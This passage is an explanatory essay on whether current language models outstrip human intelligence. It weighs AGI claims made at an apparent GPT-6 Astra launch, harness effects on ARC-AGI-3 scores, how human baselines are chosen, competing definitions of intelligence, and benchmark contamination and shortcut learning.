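# Whether current language models are more intelligent than humans

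## What is being compared, and with whom

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on such models. Researchers and companies disagree about whether the strongest models are more intelligent than humans. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "the model" for several different systems and "humans" for anyone from a random adult to a Nobel laureate.

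Much of the argument uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions differ, but most describe a machine that can do many kinds of mental task, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a person. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came close to announcing AGI on September 3, 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

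Brockman's longer wording is more guarded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes that exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That seems a little harsh, since Brockman did state a personal belief, but his remark commits OpenAI to nothing that a test could refute.

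Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, went further in July 2026, saying that superhuman intelligence is already here. The published summary of an interview the following month, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), is milder, saying he believes that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it. Salesmanship explains Achiam's July remark less well than it explains Brockman's, because Achiam had announced on July 8 that he would leave the company on July 24, after nine years, as Qin Sheng (2026) reported in a Chinese news article. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a weaker claim in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025, where he wrote of systems that are "smarter than people in many ways" without specifying how many ways or which people.

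### How developers make a model

The first stage is text prediction, or pre-training. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole text.

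OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, ChatGPT conversations, and text from earlier OpenAI models. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion English words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day about 170,000 years to read.

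To predict the word that follows "the boiling point of water at sea level is", a network needs a fact as well as grammar. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this makes language a special task, because mastering it requires considerable knowledge of the world and enables many other abilities.

Pre-training produces a base network, which does little except continue documents. If a user types a quiz question, the base network may produce five more, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. So developers add training on feedback. They show the network examples of good answers, then have people or other models grade alternative answers, and adjust the network to make the preferred kind more probable. For Astra, OpenAI also had experienced professionals create examples of real office work. In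 Astra's safety documentation, OpenAI describes alignment work, meaning work to make the model behave as its makers intend, at every stage from the choice of pre-training data to the grading.

The next stage of training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises with known solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes out many attempts, each with intermediate steps. A program marks them, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to correct results. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it produces a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Because nobody has to demonstrate the solutions, the model can in principle surpass the people who set the problems. But the method needs a reliable checker, and much mental work has none, such as comforting a friend or judging whether a research question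 is worth a year of work.

The last addition is tools, which the model uses through software that engineers call a harness. The harness passes the model's output to a browser, a code interpreter or a whole desktop computer and feeds the result back as new text. A model that works through many steps this way is called an agent. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. On one set of computer-use tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

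### Which system

Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap*, a philosophical defense of attributing intelligence to machines, lists five things that writers call a large language model (LLM): the base network, the chat model, the agent with tools, the combination of a model with human helpers, and the commercial product that packages several of these. Gilestro makes strong claims about intelligence only for the last three and very few claims about base networks.

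A model's score can depend greatly on its harness, the software that runs the model and manages what it carries forward between requests. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results for the same model with two harnesses. With the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort setting. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

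OpenAI had found the same effect in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes Sol's low score to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarized the history, without changing the network, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

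ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that every company's model should face the same plain interface, and it expects a future AGI to succeed under those conditions. This is sensible for ranking models against one another, because scores from different harnesses can mislead. News coverage in September set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made the same mistake and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. But OpenAI has the better argument for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago and no tester had to play without that memory.

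Tools, by contrast, give the model an advantage. In a third harness, Astra could run code and wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Human help is harder to separate from the model's own work. OpenAI says that Astra "helped establish" a new bound on the gaps between prime numbers, which leaves unclear how much of the work the model did. The clearest choice for comparison with humans is therefore an agent, meaning a trained model with its memory and tools that nobody steers between the instruction and the result.

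### Which humans

The average adult is an obvious standard of comparison, but it is hard to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. The education requirement matters because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains, a sample of the entire world population would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and a machine could reach that "human level" more easily than the level of educated, healthy adults. The paper proposes using human data only to fix a scale, as the Celsius degree does for temperature, and then placing different human groups and different models on it. This makes results easier to compare, but anyone who claims that a model is smarter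 than humans still has to specify which group of humans they mean.

The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on who was tested, under what conditions, and whose results were counted. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they attended 90-minute sessions at a testing center in San Francisco and earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a 30-minute limit. A few clicked through with little effort. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, the baseline represents better performance than the typical tester's.

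ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because people may have solved every game collectively even if a typical tester left some unfinished or wasted moves. If the 48% also holds for the unpublished games on which ARC Prize tested Astra, Astra's score of 62.7% in the standard harness is above the average tester's but well below what people can achieve collectively.

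Experts set a higher bar, and how high again depends on the study's design. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing AI experiments, recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The better of two randomly chosen experts ranks, on average, above two-thirds of all such experts, so a model that just misses this baseline may still outperform the typical expert. The human baseline also included some help from AI, since the experts had Claude Opus 4.8 to write their code, though they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

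A stricter test compares the model with the best person alive instead of a recruited expert. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets a similar bar in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes "powerful AI" as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. No human meets that description, so the comparison is really with a composite of many specialists. A machine could do worse than each specialist in that person's own field and still know far more than any of them outside it.

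People also work in groups, use libraries and computers, and spend years on a problem. Most tests leave all of this out, and time limits alone can favor the machine. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself but does it faster. That speed would look like superior ability in a half-hour test, but the gap might vanish if he had a month.

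### Three readings of the claim

The weakest reading of the claim is that models are better than most people at most mental tasks. It holds if, on more than half of the tasks, the model outscores more than half of the people. The result can depend on which tasks are included, since a list of sixty school-type exams and forty practical jobs could give a different verdict from a list of forty exams and sixty jobs. Testing the claim would require a broad set of tasks, chosen before anyone saw the results, and a representative sample of adults who did them under the same conditions as the model.

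OpenAI's charter comes close to this reading but weights tasks by pay, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forlini describes an OpenAI definition that has "all" such work instead of "most", which is a far more demanding standard. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra with five other models but not with people, so the announcement lacks the human comparison that both definitions require.

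On the expert reading, the claim is that models are better than the specialists in every field. A single field in which good specialists still do better would refute it. Confirming it would require comparing models with specialists in each field, on long, realistic tasks, with the specialists using their normal tools. Model scores alone do not settle the claim, whether they are high or low. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but without specialists' scores on the same tasks, the 41.4% could be above or below what a good professional would score.

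People who simply say that AI is smarter than us often seem to mean that models have more of one general capacity. That would require more than outperforming people on many tasks. Models' success on unrelated tasks would have to be correlated, as it tends to be in people, so that one number predicts results on tasks nobody has tried yet. The tests would also have to measure the same thing in models and people. Musser separates breadth from level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. A machine can therefore be general without being more intelligent than a person, so Brockman's statement about AGI does not by itself imply Achiam's about superhuman intelligence.

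Skill at learning is one candidate for the single capacity. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By its count of actions, Astra with its reasoning preserved is ahead of the human baseline, having needed fewer actions on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. By that measure, a model trained on 170,000 years' worth of reading is a very slow learner.

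## What "intelligence" means in this dispute

People who disagree about whether models are more intelligent than humans may agree about what the models have done. They differ over whether to measure intelligence by success at tasks or by ease of learning them. A model trained on much of the public web may outperform almost everyone on the first measure but do worse than a toddler on the second.

### Success in every environment

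The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most ambitious definition of intelligence as success. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turn this into a formula for people, animals and machines alike. An agent takes actions, and after each action its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The agent's overall score is

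Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

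In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Suppose a correct guess in round *k* earns 2^(−*k*) points, so the total cannot exceed 1. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time and has a V of 0.5, while a player who always guesses two heads has a V of 0.25. If the shortest program for the game were 20 bits long (an invented figure), the game would add 0.5 ÷ 1,048,576 to the better player's score. The full score adds up such amounts over infinitely many games, including versions with biased coins, where a player who notices the bias does better.

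Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation fitting the evidence is best. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

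Researchers can only approximate Υ. Finding K(μ) would require running every shorter program to see whether it describes the same environment, but some programs run forever and no general method can tell which. The result also depends on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, but a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that a suitable choice of computer can make any agent score as optimal.

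The formula still shows that a comparison based on success would ignore how an agent acquired its abilities, so a model would get full credit for everything it absorbed in training. Breadth would matter a great deal. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that program learns a little in almost every environment. But the formula's weights have little to do with what people care about. Describing a hospital or a law court would take an extremely long program, so success there would hardly affect the score.

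### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks success at tasks is the wrong measure of intelligence because developers can increase it by training on more data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practice unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

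Chollet argues that someone with unlimited examples from a video game could store a good response to each situation and have a program look up the closest match. The program might outplay every human and be useless for anything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

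Chollet also distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. For a neural network, the training process is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only its output. This distinction fitted the game-playing networks of 2019 better than it fits current models. A finished model can now acquire a skill during a session, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3 when it worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game. One therefore has to judge separately how efficiently training produced the model and how efficiently the model learns in use.

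DeepSeek (2026) reports that it pre-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is at least 250,000 times as many words as children encounter by the age of 13, which *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts at fewer than 100 million. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that a child hears about 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need about 2.3 million years to hear as many words as the model trained on.

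This comparison is unfair in both directions. The child also learns from sight, touch and conversation. The model's reading covers programming, tax law and dozens of languages, which few 13-year-olds have mastered. Evolution might also count as the child's pre-training, but Chollet argues that it can write very little information into genes, and only about things that stay the same over very long periods. He thinks children probably start with only basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space.

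A better test gives both learners similar amounts of language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In his model of vocabulary growth, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If κ were 1, doubling the age would double the odds, and each word heard would count as much as the one before. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children run from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. He then trained small GPT-2 networks, an old type, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and their κ stayed close to 1.

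Some of the children's acceleration may come from their maturing brains, as Frank acknowledges, and some from using familiar words to work out new ones. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. Adding more of this text improved the models' grammar acceptably, but it improved their grasp of meaning and world knowledge less than adding synthetic text did. Neither study covers in-context learning, in which a large trained model picks up a task from a description or a few examples in its prompt. Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after training on vastly more data than a child receives.

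Joscha Bach raised an objection with Musser in September 2026 that concerns computing power as well as reading. He says a truly intelligent system should not need vast amounts of computation for the simplest query and would be "much more compact than us". This is a reasonable description of a superhuman learner, but it seems too strict as a condition for general intelligence, because people do not meet it either. They cannot learn better than they already do from far less reading.

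Efficiency may also be only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Legg and Hutter give the example of a young child, who adapts quickly but makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid. Most people would still go to the adult for advice.

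### The general factor

Psychologists usually start from differences between people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests.

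If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the strongest common factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k* of the variation. For ten tests, that is about 50% when *r* is 0.45, and 10%, the share of a single test, when *r* is 0.

A factor of this kind describes correlations across a group of people, so it cannot be derived from one person's scores alone. Even a strong factor does not show that the brain contains a single corresponding mechanism, and psychologists have disputed for a century whether one exists. Chollet draws a comparison with sport, where results in running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate and yield a factor for physical fitness, although fitness depends on many parts of the body.

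Models also show such a factor. Krakauer treated 19 models from 2023 to 2025 as the test-takers and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Studies of models from before 2025, now of historical interest, agree less well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two of them, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds one general factor but cites an earlier study that found three.

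The factor may have quite different causes in models. Companies build each model to beat its predecessors, so scores on every benchmark rise together over time. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models also share much of their training text, and companies tune them to well-known benchmarks. If companies began to build one model for mathematics and another for law, the correlations could disappear, however capable each model was. Krakauer sees an early sign of this on four benchmarks, where the factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

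Even if the percentages matched, they would not place people and models on one scale. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally probably has an excellent memory and does well on other tests, but we can't infer any other ability from a calculator doing the same multiplication. Language and reasoning may also be related differently in people and models. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in models. Anyone who gives a model an IQ score is assuming that scores on different tests are correlated in the same way for models as for people, which data from people alone cannot establish.

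### Generality, and whether anyone has it

Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, including data and energy. He counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan and perform useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

Bennett calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This definition can't rank a model against a person, because each can plainly do things the other cannot. He also argues that software alone has no fixed level of intelligence, because success depends on the program, the hardware and the environment together. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose sharply when only the harness changed, which supports this argument.

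Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, denies that general intelligence exists. He called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player ever but is far weaker than programs that are not particularly difficult to write.

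Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealized general-purpose computers) and that such a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also drew the opposite lesson from chess, finding it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the 747.

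Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. This seems right. Hassabis's argument would also apply to an ordinary laptop with enough memory, since it could run any learning program, but nobody calls a laptop with no software generally intelligent.

LeCun's side also has a weakness, because it counts problems that nobody could ever care about. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. By that standard, a person does no better than random guessing. Chollet agrees that human intellect is specialized, but points out that the problems that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible problems. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many tasks the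 word "general" should cover. Researchers can compare people with models without settling that, as long as they state the range of tasks.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, also says there is no general intelligence, but for a different reason. She argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that abilities can conflict. For example, young children's minds change rapidly, which makes them fast learners but poor long-term planners. If many abilities conflict like this, no single system could be best at everything.

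Neither LeCun nor Hassabis was defending the models of the day. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's view that language models are not intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. This view is close to Chollet's. Hassabis said in January 2026 that the systems of that time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). He evidently distinguishes generality in principle from human-level performance.

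Agüera y Arcas draws a similar line between generality and level, but he requires less for generality. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), he and Norvig argued that the models of that year were already general, although they invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They pointed to the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input the models could handle, and to in-context learning, which lets a model attempt tasks its designers never envisioned. In their view, a model with no flaws, not even those people share, would be a superintelligence. Others include level in the definition. Chen and colleagues, whose essay Erika Johnson summarizes, require depth as well as breadth, and Hendrycks and colleagues require the proficiency of a well-educated adult.

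Separating breadth from performance is useful, but breadth still needs some standard of performance, since a system that attempts every task and fails them all is hardly general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that models perform "competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, that someone can pose in ordinary language, and that has a measurable result. This range excludes physical work and any work whose quality nobody can measure. A model can be general within this range and still do worse than most people at every task in it.

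### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular cases.

| Definition | Pocket calculator | Octopus | Person who can form no new memories | Current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: success across environments | Very low | Above the calculator | Below most adults | Probably high, but not computable |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | None | Some, mostly outside the range of human tasks | Low for lasting skills | Low in training, possibly high in use |
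| General factor | Does not apply | Unknown | Can be normal | Measurable only against other models |
| Bennett: artificial scientist | No | No | Not without notes or help | Open |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | No | No | Yes | Yes |

LeCun would say that none of the four is general. Hassabis's argument applies to both the person and the model, provided the person has paper or some other outside memory.

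The octopus shows how much some definitions depend on human interests. Chollet remarks that its camouflage is complex and highly adaptable, but people do not see it as intelligent because it is so unlike anything they do. He still limits his own definition to human tasks because, he argues, people cannot yet meaningfully test any others. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, success of any kind would count toward the octopus's intelligence. Octopuses might also have a general factor, since Krakauer cites evidence for one in mice, but finding out would require testing a large number of octopuses. The requirement that tasks come in ordinary language excludes the octopus, which seems to be a fault in the requirement.

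Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he still had an above-average IQ and could hold a conversation. Legg and Hutter use a toy example to show how memory affects their score. In a game that rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down", a learning program can find the winning strategy only if it takes its previous move into account. Molaison could have managed that game, but he would have failed at any task that required remembering the previous day. He would also score low on Chollet's measure, but above zero, because practice improved his ability to trace shapes in a mirror. Few people would call him unintelligent, which counts against treating lasting learning as the whole of intelligence.

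A current model has a limitation similar to Molaison's. Its internal numbers stay fixed unless its developers train it further, so it loses whatever it works out in a session unless the harness saves notes. Anyone who says this makes models unintelligent has to explain why it would not make Molaison unintelligent too. One possible answer is that Molaison had spent 27 years learning efficiently before the surgery, whereas the model needed trillions of words. But that difference matters only if efficiency counts as part of intelligence, as it does for Chollet. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, how either of them acquired their abilities makes no difference.

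## Whether benchmark scores measure intelligence

The most common argument that models are more intelligent than people starts from benchmark scores. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives examples in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The journal *Nature* reported that AI systems nearly match or exceed people at reading comprehension and competition mathematics, and Sam Altman claimed that ChatGPT diagnoses illness better than most doctors. People who argue this way rarely spell out their reasoning, but it seems to be:

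1. Models outscore people on many tests.
2. The tests measure mental abilities, in models as well as in people.
3. Those abilities together make up intelligence.
4. Therefore, models are more intelligent than people.

### Where the human score comes from

Many benchmarks have no human score to compare with a model's. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit for human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. As Kang and colleagues stress, the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports whether they were.

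In a test of how much such details matter, 120 people each answered 240 two-choice questions drawn from ten of these benchmarks. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as people wanted, and they read the question either before or after seeing it. The online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image briefly and read the question afterward, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people in the first condition, but only 6 beat those in the second.

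Those six included the two newest models in the sample, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The viewing conditions did not change the verdict for them. A poorly documented baseline matters most when a model is close to human level, as seven of the older or smaller models were.

The benchmark V\*, which requires finding small details in large photographs, has a published human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% in the best of their four conditions, where guessing would give 50%. Their participants saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in, which probably explains much of the gap. A model that scored 80% would be well below the published human score but well above the one Kang and colleagues measured. Human accuracy also fell by 16 to 21 points when they restored the original two to five answer options on some of the questions.

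*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It also warns against small samples. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average is almost 7 points for five people and 1.5 for a hundred. Pay and preparation also affect people's scores. ARC-AGI-3's testers earned a bonus for every game they solved, which gave them an incentive that unpaid volunteers would lack.

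None of this shows that people are ahead. A careless baseline can make people look worse than they are, for example when they get only an 80-millisecond glimpse, or better than they are, for example when researchers count only the best attempt. The claim that models outscore people therefore has to be checked one benchmark at a time.

### Questions the models may have seen

A high score shows ability only if the model works out the answers. If its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall the answers instead. Mitchell gives the early example of GPT-4, released in 2023, which did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

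*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) looks for contamination in MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that companies long used to compare models. It tests GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, which all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are now old.

In their first experiment, Reddy and Karmakar took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening of each. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this test, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The share in philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions. They also estimate that contamination added about 4 points to models' accuracy. To get this figure, they multiplied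 the accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04), so it is more an assumption than a measurement.

The second experiment tested whether models depend on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions in two ways, once in different words and once by describing the key people or things instead of naming them. The six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Indirect wording lowered their scores by 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

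These drops are hard to interpret. An indirect description can make a question harder for anyone, and Reddy and Karmakar did not test the new versions on people. Accuracy on the original wording also averages 61.5% in their results by model but 66.0% in their results by subject, although both cover the same answers, so either the overall drop is too small or the drops by subject are too large. The web search does not directly support their argument that law and ethics suffered most because those fields were heavily contaminated. The questions came from Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, and neither is among the fifteen subjects in which the search found the most contamination. Their argument relies instead on neighboring subjects such as accounting and philosophy.

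In the third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar asked the models to restore missing text, either the original wording of one wrong answer option or one long word in the question. They flagged a question if a model reproduced at least half of the option or the exact word, which happened for 72.5% of questions on average. They conclude that the models had memorized most of the test.

That conclusion is too strong. Filling in a missing word from its context is close to what language models learn in pre-training, so they should often succeed on a question they have never seen. Wrong options can be predictable too. If three of them are "both true", "both false" and "only the first is true", the fourth is easy to guess. The experiment needed a control group of newly written questions to show how often a model succeeds without having seen the text. Reproducing a wrong option word for word is better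 evidence of memory, and the models did that 14.2% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 got 29.2% of the original questions right, when guessing would give 25%, and it never restored a word or option exactly. It seems more likely that Reddy and Karmakar's software misread the model's output than that, as they suggest, the model stores questions in a compressed conceptual form.

Many MMLU questions are on the web with their answers, and some older models could reproduce parts of them, but this audit doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. Test questions may have more ways to enter the training data of current models. For example, GPT-6 Astra's training text includes ChatGPT conversations as well as web pages, and users may well paste exam questions into a chat.

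### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also do well on unseen questions without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 (not a language model) that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to answer "malignant" if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions. It would keep scoring well on similar photographs but could fail badly in a clinic without rulers.

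Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which Mitchell discusses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, but was reacting to small movements that questioners made without noticing. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by having people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. Mitchell recommends the same kind of control experiment for models, and says that researchers who study babies and animals spend years learning to design them. AI researchers have not generally adopted these methods.

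Another difficulty is that exams written for people rely on assumptions about who is taking them. One assumption Mitchell identifies is that the test-taker has not memorized large parts of the internet. A bar exam can cover a small sample of the law because a student who knows that sample has probably studied the rest and learned to reason about it. A model might answer the same questions using a method that would not work on a client's case.

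Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter go further in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). They say that the understanding a person needs for the bar exam transfers to the job, but they think a model's good result measures nothing beyond performance on the exam itself. This seems too sweeping. Researchers can test whether models with better exam results also do better legal work by giving the same models both kinds of task. Mitchell's argument shows that they have to run this test, because they can't assume that findings about law students apply to models.

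### Reading an ability off a score

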